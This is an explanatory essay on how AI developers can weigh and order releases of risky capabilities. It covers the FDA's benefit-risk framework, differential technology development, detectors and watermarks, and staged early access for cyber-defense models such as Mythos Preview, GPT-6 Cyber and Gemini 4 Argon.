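The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regularly decides whether to allow the sale of products that help some people and hurt others. Its guidance for drug companies, *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), describes a structured framework for making this decision qualitatively rather than with a single calculation. Reviewers consider the condition the drug treats, the current treatment options, the drug's benefits, and its risks together with ways to manage them. For each of these, they record the evidence and uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in another. They then write an overall judgment.

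The table below applies the same headings to a voice cloner for patients who are losing their speech.

| Heading | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Surgery or illness takes away speech, sometimes within days | Serious, and often urgent |
| Current options | Stock voices and recorded phrases; older voice-banking systems need longer recordings | Partial substitutes |
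| Benefit | Clones resemble the patient's voice; no good evidence yet on daily life | Likely, but of uncertain size |
| Risk and risk management | Strangers could use the tool for fraud; clinics could confirm each patient's identity and consent | Low through clinics, much higher for open access |

On this evidence, a reviewer could reasonably approve access through clinics and refuse open access until the company has better data. The framework also helps identify which facts would change that judgment. For example, a trial showing that patients did just as well with stock voices would greatly weaken the case for cloning.

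Several of the FDA's principles suit AI releases. The agency tolerates more risk and uncertainty when a disease is serious and patients have no good alternative, and less when safer treatments already exist. If a drug does more harm than good in the general population, the FDA may still approve it for a group in which the benefits outweigh the risks. It can also consider whether patients would notice early that a drug wasn't helping and stop taking it. A release that the developer can withdraw has a similar advantage.

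For some drugs, such as opioid painkillers, the FDA also considers misuse, addiction and accidental exposure, both among patients and among people who were never supposed to take the drug. This is the closest parallel to voice cloning, where most of the harm falls on people who never use the product.

The framework has disadvantages too. It doesn't assign weights to the benefits and risks, so two reviewers could fill in the same table and reach different verdicts. The FDA also acknowledges that it may refuse a drug that some patients would knowingly accept, if it expects more harm than benefit across the whole population and can't identify who would gain most.

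Drugs are also easier to assess than most AI features. A company applies to sell a drug for a stated use and has to provide substantial evidence that it works. A general-purpose voice cloner has no single use, and its developer may change it every few months. The framework would therefore work best for a release with a stated purpose and a defined group of users. A company releasing the cloner to everyone could still fill in the table, but it would need a separate one for each major use, and the row on risk would have to cover anyone who could receive a call that uses a cloned voice.

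## Deciding which capabilities should come first

A release that would do more harm than good today may become worthwhile once people have better defenses. In the voice-cloning example, full release was worse than the patients-only version because of the fraud it caused. If banks first adopted a check that stopped half of that fraud, full release would be better. The company could therefore release the tool to patients first, then to everyone once banks had adopted the check.

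Deciding which capabilities should come first is a small case of differential technology development, which means influencing the order in which technologies arrive so that those that reduce risk come before those that increase it.

### From leaky bans to a better order

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on threats to humanity's survival. He first explained why bans are weak. If a technology could make a lot of money and needs no rare materials or large factories, somebody will probably develop it. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal if the technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild.

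People can influence how fast technologies arrive, and sometimes in what order. Bostrom wanted them to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biology, that would mean promoting vaccines, drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) finds this too dismissive of bans. House locks won't stop a determined burglar, but they are still worth having. He suggests that opponents of nuclear power stopped or delayed some types of reactor without a direct ban, by making them too expensive to develop.

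*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposed delaying technologies that increase risk and advancing three kinds that reduce it: safety, defensive and substitute technologies. Its model was clean energy, since low-emission technologies can limit the damage that other technologies do to the climate. The examples in the third column below come from a chapter by coauthor Sandberg in *Differential Technology Development*. The last column applies the same categories to voice cloning.

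| Kind of technology | How it reduces risk | Example | Voice cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Modifies the risky technology | Carbon capture at a power plant | A cloner that requires the speaker to read a consent phrase |
| Defensive | Protects people without modifying the risky technology | Seat belts and airbags | A bank system that delays unusual transfers |
| Substitute | Provides the same benefit with less risk | Solar power | A stock voice for a company that needs a narrator |

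These categories help a reviewer see who has to act. A developer can add a safety technology to its own product, but it can't make banks install a defense or customers accept a substitute.

### Foreseeing effects and changing the timing

The approach requires that somebody can foresee what a technology will do and that somebody can change when it arrives relative to other technologies. Sandbrink and colleagues concluded that both are sometimes possible. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024) reached the same conclusion and gave the approach a new name.

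Sandberg describes three situations in which foresight is easier:

- The risk follows from a defining feature. Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, so people could tell that nuclear weapons would be more destructive long before anyone built one.
- The technology improves in small steps. The steady fall in the cost of reading DNA suggests that people will eventually find it almost impossible to keep their genomes private.
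- The technology spreads slowly, so people can watch its effects and respond, as they did with car safety.

He also gives examples of spectacular failures. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet officials told the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev that his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar had no significant military value, and military censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design a stealth bomber.

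Voice cloning is one of the easier cases, because it imitates particular people and fraud is an obvious use. The effects of a general-purpose model are much harder to foresee.

Changing the timing can mean speeding up one technology or slowing down another. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program probably brought nuclear weapons and the moon landing forward by a decade or more, but Sandberg considers them poor models, because rivalry between states motivated them and each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Solar power is a better model. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by almost 90%, so early support can start a cycle of lower prices and higher sales. Extra money also tends to make the most difference in neglected fields, where the first studies produce a lot of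 knowledge.

Attempts to slow technologies down have had mixed results, and Sandberg found no ban that was fully effective. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, and when a single authority makes and enforces the decision. An international ban on blinding laser weapons, which came into force in 1998, has wide support, and there seems to be little interest in building them. But the US government largely failed to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s, because people could easily copy the code and send it abroad.

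A small voice model with open weights resembles encryption in this respect, while a frontier model is easier to control, at least until somebody publishes or steals the weights. Even when a technology can't be stopped, restrictions on selling it may limit its use. For example, a 2006 US law stopped banks and card companies from processing payments for online gambling, though it didn't outlaw the gambling itself. People could still get around the law, but it kept a gambling market aimed at Americans from growing.

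### Who would build the defenses

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related program in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. He calls it d/acc, short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. His follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), argues that people should build technologies that favor defense over attack without giving central authorities more power. Buterin doesn't want safety to depend on "the good guys" being in charge, because governments and companies can create dangers themselves. His examples of defensive technologies include air filtering against disease, vaccines with openly published recipes, and Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to misleading posts.

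For voice cloning, this would favor defenses that people can use without trusting the developer, such as a family password, over a detector that only the company selling the cloner can run.

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who expect AI to surpass humans within a few years. If they are right, there isn't enough time to build all these defenses, so governments must also slow down the dangerous work. He first suggests making the users of AI legally liable, since they decide what to do with it. Companies that build AI or offer it as a service would also be liable, since they are more likely to be able to pay. He would also consider making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause catastrophic harm, which would give hospitals, laboratories and data centers a reason to secure their systems.

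If liability isn't enough, Buterin would support a "soft pause", the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. One version would require industrial AI chips to receive weekly signatures from three international bodies, any of which could stop all the chips by refusing to sign. This fits awkwardly with his dislike of central control. He tries to limit the problem by making the signatures all-or-nothing, so nobody could switch off a rival's chips and keep their own running.

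Some defenses appear without any such plan, through a process Nielsen calls the safety loop. When a product harms its customers quickly and visibly, companies have to make it safer or lose sales. For example, three Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed in their first year of service. The Comet never really recovered, and other manufacturers quickly learned to make much safer planes. The loop works poorly when the harm is slow, hard to measure or spread across many people, or when it falls on someone other than the customer.

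Voice cloning has the last of these problems, so market pressure alone is unlikely to produce enough protection. Taxing the harm could restore some of that pressure, and economists tend to prefer this remedy, but Nielsen notes that many solutions so far have come from a mix of government action and open collaboration. A reviewer who finds that a defense is missing should ask who would pay to build it.

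### Marks and detectors for synthetic media

For a single release, the question is which protective tool should exist first and whether it is ready. A tool is ready if it works against this particular capability, even when people try to evade it, and if the people at risk have it. Sandberg adds, from earlier research on technological fixes, that a fix is more likely to succeed if it acts directly on the cause of the problem, if people can agree on whether it worked, and if it improves an existing standard technique.

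Two tools are often discussed for identifying AI-generated images, video and sound. A provenance mark records where a file came from, either in signed data attached to the file or in a hidden pattern within it. A detector is a program that estimates from the content alone whether AI produced it.

A developer can have provenance marks ready on launch day, as OpenAI did with the watermarks on Sora's videos. But marks identify only the output of generators whose developers add them. An unmarked video may be genuine, come from another generator, or have lost its mark in editing. Marks also depend on other companies, whose apps must preserve and display them for viewers to benefit. A parent who gets a phone call in a cloned voice has no file to inspect, so a delay on large transfers would probably protect more people from this kind of fraud than a mark in the audio.

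Detectors don't need cooperation from the generator's developer, but their usefulness depends on how common fakes are. Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine videos. If a video site receives a million uploads and 1% are fake, the detector flags 9,000 fakes and 49,500 genuine videos, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct. If a newsroom uses the same detector on suspicious clips, half of which are fake, about 95% of its alarms are correct. The detector might be ready for the newsroom but not for the site. Making it public would help more newsrooms, but it would also let forgers test their videos against it until one went undetected.

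Both tools leave the fake in circulation and depend on somebody responding to the warning, so neither acts directly on the cause of the harm. They do little for the victim of a fake sexual image, who may suffer even if every viewer knows it is fake. A developer that cites a watermark as its safeguard should say which victims the watermark would protect.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Software security offers a more encouraging example. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with a company called Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what a specification requires, used to take experts years and was therefore impractical for most software.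 Anthropic presented the proofs as a response to AI that can now easily find and exploit bugs.

The project began with existing tests for fuzzers. A fuzzer tries a random sample of the possible inputs, whereas a proof can cover every input up to a stated size. Software converted the tests into formal specifications, and Claude then had to prove that the program would not fail on any input of up to 64 megabytes, according to OpenNET's *Anthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. The proofs run to about 180 million lines. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

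These proofs meet Sandberg's conditions well. Fixing a security hole removes the cause of the harm, people can agree on what counts as a crash, and the work builds on tests that programmers already use. A proof also has an advantage over an ordinary search for bugs, which may miss something that a better attacker later finds. If a proof correctly rules out a type of error, even a much more capable model can't find an error of that type, as long as the program runs under the conditions the proof assumes.

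Those conditions are fairly narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees cover 239 specified entry points into the libraries, within a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, a type of processor. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, points out that x86 processors are much more widely used, though harder to model. He announced what his team believes is the first published proof to cover a complete run of a common type of x86 Linux program. His announcement came eight days after Anthropic's, so the gap between the two processors may close quickly.

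The choice of specification is a more lasting limit. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) explains that a checked proof establishes only that a model of the program meets its specification. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. A banking program that never crashes could still show one customer another customer's account. Such a logic bug breaks the software's intended rules, often without causing a failure that automated tools can detect. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that the simplest of four ways of using language models to look for these bugs worked best. That helps defenders, but finding some logic bugs doesn't prove that no others remain.

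Software owners also have to install the verified code. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists this as a barrier, along with missing tools and high costs, and predicts that AI will reduce the cost of writing proofs more than it reduces organizational inertia. Buterin's suggestion to hold owners liable when their equipment is hacked might help.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model that could write exploits, and in July it put Opus 5 on general sale. It did not publish the proofs until three months later, so a reviewer in April would have had to conclude that this defense was not ready. But the proofs depended on a very capable model, so the company could not have finished them before building one. The most it could have done was use such a model for defense before selling access to it.

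### If somebody will build it anyway

Many people doubt that changing the order in which capabilities arrive achieves much, because they think anything that can be built will be built. Sandberg discusses a formal version of this idea, Bostrom's technology completion conjecture. According to the conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops.

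The unilateralist's curse is one reason to take the conjecture seriously. If any one of several independent groups can release a technology, the most optimistic group decides for everyone. Suppose a release would be a mistake, and each group has a 10% chance of misjudging it and going ahead. The chance that at least one group does so is 41% with five groups and 88% with 20.

The conjecture is about what people will eventually build, so even if it is true, the order could still matter a great deal. Sandberg gives the example of vaccines, which could have come before long-range sea voyages and might then have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas. The curse also works in reverse for protective tools, because a good defense that most funders wrongly reject will still exist if one of them pays for it.

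For a single developer, the strength of the objection depends on how soon a rival would offer the same capability. If a rival is six months behind, withholding the capability gains at most six months, which is worth little unless somebody uses the time to build or install the defense. A developer that justifies a delay this way should be able to say who will do that work and what they expect to finish before the rival catches up.

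### When one model serves both sides

Attack and defense are especially hard to separate in general-purpose AI. The skills that let Claude fix a software library also help it break into one, so a developer can't build the defensive model first and the offensive one later. Sandberg accepts that the approach is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict. Bostrom considered a development neutral for security if it helped attack and defense equally, unless responsible countries made it.

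The main reply is that a developer can still control the order in which people get the model. Differential access means giving defenders a capability earlier, or on better terms, than likely attackers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, describes three approaches to AI tools for cybersecurity in *Asymmetry by Design*:

- Promote Access is for lower-risk capabilities. The developer makes them openly available and actively encourages important defenders to adopt them.
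- Manage Access is for medium-risk capabilities. The developer controls who gets them and gives some defenders priority.
- Deny by Default is for higher-risk capabilities. The developer restricts them to selected defenders.

The approaches form a continuum, and even the strictest end gives some defenders access. A developer can also set different rules for different skills of one model. For Opus 5, Anthropic's rules were close to Promote Access for finding flaws in source code but stricter for writing exploits.

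Differential access works only if defenders can use their advantage. A large software company may fix its code within weeks, while a small hospital may not know which programs it runs. IAPS therefore tells developers to consider how mature a defender's security is, as well as its role. The advantage is also temporary, and early-access programs differ in how long they last.

Another difficulty is who chooses the defenders. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, accepts that Anthropic seemed to be acting responsibly when it held back Mythos Preview, but objects to a private company deciding alone which critical infrastructure to defend first. Fifty companies, however well chosen, can't replace the expertise of the whole research community, which includes specialists in medical devices, industrial control systems and less common programming languages.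 The essay argues for giving these specialists broader structured access. Wider access would be fairer and would probably help uncover more flaws, but every extra user also makes a leak or a stolen password more likely.

### Poor forecasts and convenient labels

Judgments about which technologies reduce risk can be unreliable, as the history of differential technology development shows. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the technologies especially worth promoting. He recognized its dangers but thought it could help with other threats, such as self-replicating machines. Nielsen suspects few people would now count work on superintelligence as differential technology development, though he finds it plausible that such AI will be essential for building defenses.

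Even familiar defenses can help an attacker. A missile shield protects the country that has it, but Nielsen notes that many analysts thought the shield Ronald Reagan proposed would make an American first strike more likely by reducing the fear of retaliation. A government could use a vaccine in an attack by protecting its own side and then spreading the disease. Nielsen regards vaccines as defensive overall, but he doubts that the category of defensive technology is defined well enough to guide long-range funding.

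Forecasting the effects of a single release is usually easier, because a reviewer only needs to look a year or two ahead and can often watch a limited group of users first. Sandberg adds that people often disagree about whether a technology is good or bad, but less often about what would make it safer. For example, supporters and opponents of voice cloning could both welcome a delay on suspicious bank transfers.

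The ambiguity also lets a company call almost any hacking tool defensive, since security teams test their own systems by attacking them. To check the label, a reviewer can ask how much the tool adds to what defenders and attackers each already have. A program that proposes a patch for every flaw it finds probably favors maintainers, who can install the patch, while one that produces only working exploits probably does not. Nielsen recommends that independent evaluators with different backgrounds reassess such claims regularly. Some claims are much easier to check than others. Anyone who has a program and its proof can run the proof checker, but only the developer has the usage records that would show whether defenders or attackers benefit more from its model.

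## Choosing who gets access first and for how long

A developer that neither fully releases a capability nor withholds it has to choose the first users and decide how long only they will have access. Defenders need enough time to make use of their head start, but the longer the period lasts, the longer everyone else goes without something useful. Developers have tried periods from 13 days to nine months.

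### GPT-2's nine months

OpenAI ran the best-known early staged release in 2019, with its language model GPT-2. The model could continue a passage in fairly convincing prose, and OpenAI worried people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. Stein-Perlman's *Staged release* quotes the schedule from OpenAI's final report. The company published a version with 124 million weights in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

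OpenAI hoped to use the intervals between releases to watch for misuse and to learn how well people and software could recognize the model's writing. In May it also published samples from all four sizes, including the two it had not yet released. Researchers could use these samples to train detectors and look for bias six months before OpenAI let the public download the largest model.

By November OpenAI reported seeing no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the full model's output at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million version. The last increase in size therefore raised credibility much less than the one before, which was useful to know before releasing the full model. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too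 low to rely on alone.

The finding about misuse was weaker evidence. Someone who planned to abuse GPT-2 had a good reason to wait for the best version, so seeing little misuse of the smaller ones didn't reveal much about the largest. OpenAI also published the weights at every stage, so it could have stopped further releases but couldn't have withdrawn earlier ones. It didn't say in advance what result would make it stop.

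Some machine learning researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity and complained that they couldn't check its work without the model. In August, two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the 1.5-billion-weight model, which they said had cost about $50,000 in computing. As a result, people who wanted a model of that size had to wait about six months instead of nine.

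For GPT-2, "staged release" meant publishing weaker versions first. The term has since become vaguer, as Stein-Perlman points out. Most leading models now run on their developers' servers, so a staged release can also mean giving the full model to fewer people or switching off some of its functions.

### Mythos Preview and its first users

Anthropic gave the full Claude Mythos Preview to a small group on April 7, 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

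The first results came after six weeks, when Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the earlier Opus 4.6. The comparison is rough because Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, but it fixed the flaws before the public could use the model.

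Open-source software, much of it maintained by volunteers, was harder to repair. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects and tracked how many of the apparently serious flaws reached each step.

| Step | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| Security specialists assessed it | 1,752 |
| They confirmed it was real | 1,587 |
| They confirmed it was high or critical | 1,094 |
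| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers (including some flaws that nobody had assessed first) | 530 |
| The maintainers patched it | 75 |

Only 14% of the reported flaws had a known patch by late May. Anthropic expected many more soon, since maintainers normally have 90 days before details become public. It may also have missed some unannounced patches. But some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, though that presumably excludes flaws still unpatched.

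Companies repairing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, business customers of Claude Security, a separate product, used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Those flaws may have been less serious, but the difference still suggests that a developer should choose its first users partly for their ability to fix what they find, and pay for repairs where the users can't. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organizations, which is small compared with the $100 million in free use of the model.

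On June 2 Anthropic widened the program to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, adding industries such as power, water and health care. It estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. About 200 organizations then had Mythos Preview, but Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, so the others could not wait indefinitely for access.

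Later that month, after Anthropic had released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the US government forced it to briefly suspend access to both, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. A decision made outside the company can therefore end or pause even a carefully planned stage.

### Security models from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI offers what it calls trusted access, which lets security teams apply for models that the public can't use. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported in August 2026 that the company had split its Daybreak program into Blue and Red tiers and added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for authorized vulnerability research.

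Its successor came out on November 5. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes while staying within the limits researchers set. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave it to a small number of approved customers because of concern that it could make cyberattacks much more powerful in the wrong hands. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's test results. The model wrote working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 known Linux flaws it reproduced, compared with 166 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol with the same research setup. OpenAI raised its rating for this line of models from High to Critical and said it would later extend access to every customer in the Red tier.

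Google's limited stage was much shorter. On September 30, 2026, Google announced Argon, a general-purpose model for coding, office work and cyber defense (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Outside Google, only members of its Fairwind Program could use it at first. The program prioritizes defenders such as governments, health care providers and telecommunications services (Google DeepMind, *Fairwind Program*). According to Riley (2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders first*), more than 650 organizations had joined since September 3, and they received a version of Argon without its cybersecurity guardrails.

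Google's next step was to be offering Argon to paying developers and subscribers to its most expensive plan, but Kanchwala, in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, noted that it gave no date for a general launch. Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, wrote that the expansion would start once Google was convinced the model was robust enough. That took 13 days, and on October 13 Kavukcuoglu announced that Argon was available to everyone. Moon (2026), in *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*, reported that it had also reached Google's search engine.

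By early December 2026, access to the three companies' models looked like this:

| Model | First users outside the company | Who has access now |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organizations, from April 7 | Project Glasswing members, who are moving to a program with newer Mythos models |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers, from November 5 | Approved customers only, with the rest of the Red tier to follow |
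| Gemini 4 Argon | Fairwind members, from September 30 | Everyone, since October 13 |

Anthropic's newer program, launched on October 6, has three tiers, and security professionals apply for the one that suits their work. Anthropic is moving Glasswing members into its Specialized Access tier. On November 30 it opened Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the US public sector, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026). The public still gets the more restricted Fable models.

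Thirteen days is a very short head start, judging by Anthropic's data. If a Fairwind member used Argon to find a serious flaw on the first day and took the average two weeks to patch it, the patch would have been ready a day after the public launch, and users would still have had to install it. The members may have kept another advantage, since Google designed the public version to refuse requests that could help with cyberattacks. The size of that advantage depends on how well the refusals hold up against determined attackers.

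### A race between patch and exploit

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, July 2026) tries to work out how long a defender's head start should last. It describes a game between a laboratory with a new AI model, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first by choosing the length of a window, measured in weekly rounds. The defender gets the new model at once, while the attacker has to use the previous one until the window closes. A window of zero is an ordinary public release. The laboratory can instead choose an embargo, which keeps the model from both sides for all 48 rounds of the game.

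The other two players, a defender and an attacker, then race over one or more software flaws. The defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker must find the flaw and write an exploit. Each week, each side can attempt one step on one flaw. Shipping always succeeds, and the chance of success at every other step depends on the side's AI model.

Users remain at risk after a patch ships until they install it. In the model, about 11% of users install it each week, so full protection takes nine weeks. This matches an industry average of 63 days for fixing known flaws. The patch also gives the attacker a second route, because comparing the old and new versions of the program shows what changed. The attacker uses this route most when users install updates slowly, and stops using it if about 45% or more of them install the patch each week.

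A week of exploiting a flaw that nobody has patched costs the defender one unit of damage, and the cost falls as users install the patch. The laboratory chooses the window that maximizes

U(W) = u(W) − c × W

Here u(W) is the defender's welfare, which is negative because it consists of damage and the cost of defensive work. The loss from keeping the model from the public for another week is c. Lengthening the window is worthwhile as long as the extra week prevents damage greater than c.

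Landolt and colleagues first gave the attacker and the defender the same model. Better AI sped up both sides but didn't make users install patches faster. As the shared model advanced from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defender's welfare improved only slightly, from −13.79 to −13.22.

Adding up the average time each step takes shows how a head start changes the race. A step that succeeds with probability p each week takes 1/p weeks on average. The table gives the totals for a single flaw, using the study's estimates of p and leaving out the attacker's second route.

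| Models in use | Attacker has a working exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

If the attacker and the defender both have Mythos Preview, the attacker is typically ready three weeks before the patch, but if only the defender has it, the patch typically comes first.

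For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best early-access window was 12 weeks when the attacker and defender were racing over one flaw and 24 weeks when they were racing over two. The defender can work on only one flaw at a time, so a second flaw makes the job longer. With two flaws, the 24-week window improved the defender's welfare by 3.48 compared with immediate public release and reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27.

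An embargo did worse than a window because it left the defender with the old model too.

### What the 24 weeks depend on

Landolt and colleagues estimated the success rates by having GPT-5.1 play five experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. Each expert was given benchmark results and the developers' own reports, and estimated how likely each AI model was to complete each step in a week. Researchers can't easily measure these rates directly, so using expert judgment is reasonable. But five experts played by one model probably share many errors.

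The outcome of the race also depends heavily on the panel's estimates. The panel judged that the weekly chance of writing an exploit had risen more than sixfold, from 4% with GPT-4o to 26% with Mythos Preview, while the chance of successfully testing a patch had only tripled. If every rate had instead risen fivefold, both sides in the table above would need about eight weeks. Much of the change between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview comes from the panel's view that AI had improved more at attack than at defense, although *The Oracle's Gambit* attributes the attacker's advantage to the defender's longer list of steps.

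To test the effect of disagreement among the panelists, the researchers drew 150 sets of rates for each step up between models. A window beat both immediate release and an embargo in 80% to 95% of the draws. For Mythos Preview and a single flaw, the share was 95%, and most of the best windows lasted nine to 15 weeks. These results support giving defenders some head start more strongly than they support any particular number of weeks.

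The game also assumes that the attacker has no access until the window closes, so nobody steals the model, borrows a partner's password or gets a similar model from another company before then. A 24-week window starting on April 7 would have lasted until September 22, a little less than the six months that Anthropic thought its fastest rivals might need. But Anthropic itself put Opus 5 on general sale in July, with filters that blocked exploit writing but not searches of source code for flaws. The game doesn't include this kind of partial access.

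In another respect, the game makes defense too easy, because the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got. Real defenders usually can't. They also have far more than two flaws to deal with, but the researchers never went beyond three because the calculations become too large. Since a second flaw doubled the best window, the best window for an organization with hundreds of flaws and dozens of engineers could be very different.

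The weakest estimate for a release decision is the loss from each week of delay, c. Landolt and colleagues found no public data on it, so they tried a range of values and set c at 0.05, which is within the range where a limited window is the best choice. At that value, keeping a model from the public for 20 weeks does as much harm as one week of attacks on a single unpatched flaw. A 24-week window then loses 1.2 units to delay and leaves a net gain of 2.28. If the true loss were above 0.145 a week, the 24-week window would be worse than immediate release, although a shorter one might still be better.

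The study doesn't measure what the public loses by waiting, so nobody knows whether 0.145 is high or low. For Mythos Preview, the losses would include better programming help, scientific work and the repairs that small organizations outside Project Glasswing could have made. Reviewers could estimate some of these losses with the tests for a claimed benefit described earlier. They could then replace c with a figure for the capability being reviewed, which would make the game much more useful.

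### Giving defenders a reason to hurry

The defender in *The Oracle's Gambit* always makes the best use of its time, but a real company may leave serious flaws unrepaired for months because its customers would bear much of the loss. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) therefore studies the early-access window together with liability, meaning how much of the harm the defender must pay for.

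In his model, a bank and an attacker both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs what it finds, while the attacker needs only one flaw to break in. The window gives the bank time before attacks begin, and liability affects how hard the bank works during that time.

Gans finds that partial liability can be better than full liability even when the bank has a head start. Greater liability makes the bank repair more flaws, and an attacker who expects this will hurry to find one while some are left. The bank may then spend more on extra defense than the reduction in expected harm is worth. If the head start is long enough, full liability becomes the best policy, because the bank can do much of its repair work before the attacker gets access.

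But long windows also keep the model from everyone else. When wider access is very valuable, the best combination can be a shorter window with weaker liability. In other cases the best policy is to withhold the model or release it immediately. Gans also finds that if AI makes both sides better at finding flaws, staged access becomes the right policy in more situations, but the window doesn't necessarily have to be longer. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model needs a longer delay.

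These results apply when the bank's software has few flaws to begin with, which may not be true of old software. They also apply better to banks than to volunteers. If the law made unpaid open-source maintainers liable for the hundreds of flaws that Anthropic reported to them, many might give up their projects. Money and engineers would probably help them more, and the companies that build products from their code could be held liable instead.

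### When a stage may not be worth the delay

Stein-Perlman doubts that staging is worth much for most releases. He argues that new models rarely advance far beyond what people can already use, so there is little need to introduce them gradually. A developer that tested its models well, left a margin for error, made its safeguards hard to evade and monitored use would have little left to learn from a limited release. He adds that no company seemed to be doing all of this very well, and that staging would become more important once small advances could enable catastrophic misuse.

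Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 at writing exploits was clearly more than a small step, so it would justify a stage on Stein-Perlman's own reasoning, as would GPT-6 Cyber's results on Linux. Argon is a closer case. Riley reports that it scored 77.9% on DeepSWE, a test of long software engineering tasks, compared with 74.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, which had come out a week earlier. If Argon's lead in hacking was similarly small, a long delay would have protected few people, and Google's 13 days look more reasonable.

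Small gains in capability can add up across models, so a developer should compare a new model with the last one that had a staged release, rather than with the latest model on the market.

Stein-Perlman tentatively advises limiting particular functions at first. A developer could launch a model without offering fine-tuning, which lets customers train it further, or powerful scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. It could also reserve greater access for trusted users, or for a group of others small enough to monitor closely. Ordinary customers would then get most of the benefit on the first day, so much less would be lost to delay. Anthropic sold Opus 5 in a similar way.

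### What a stage has to measure

A limited release can give defenders time even if the developer learns nothing from it. But developers usually also promise to learn from early use, which takes more planning. They need to state a question they could answer during that stage, choose a measure, and set a stopping rule based on which results would lead them to widen access, wait or withdraw the capability.

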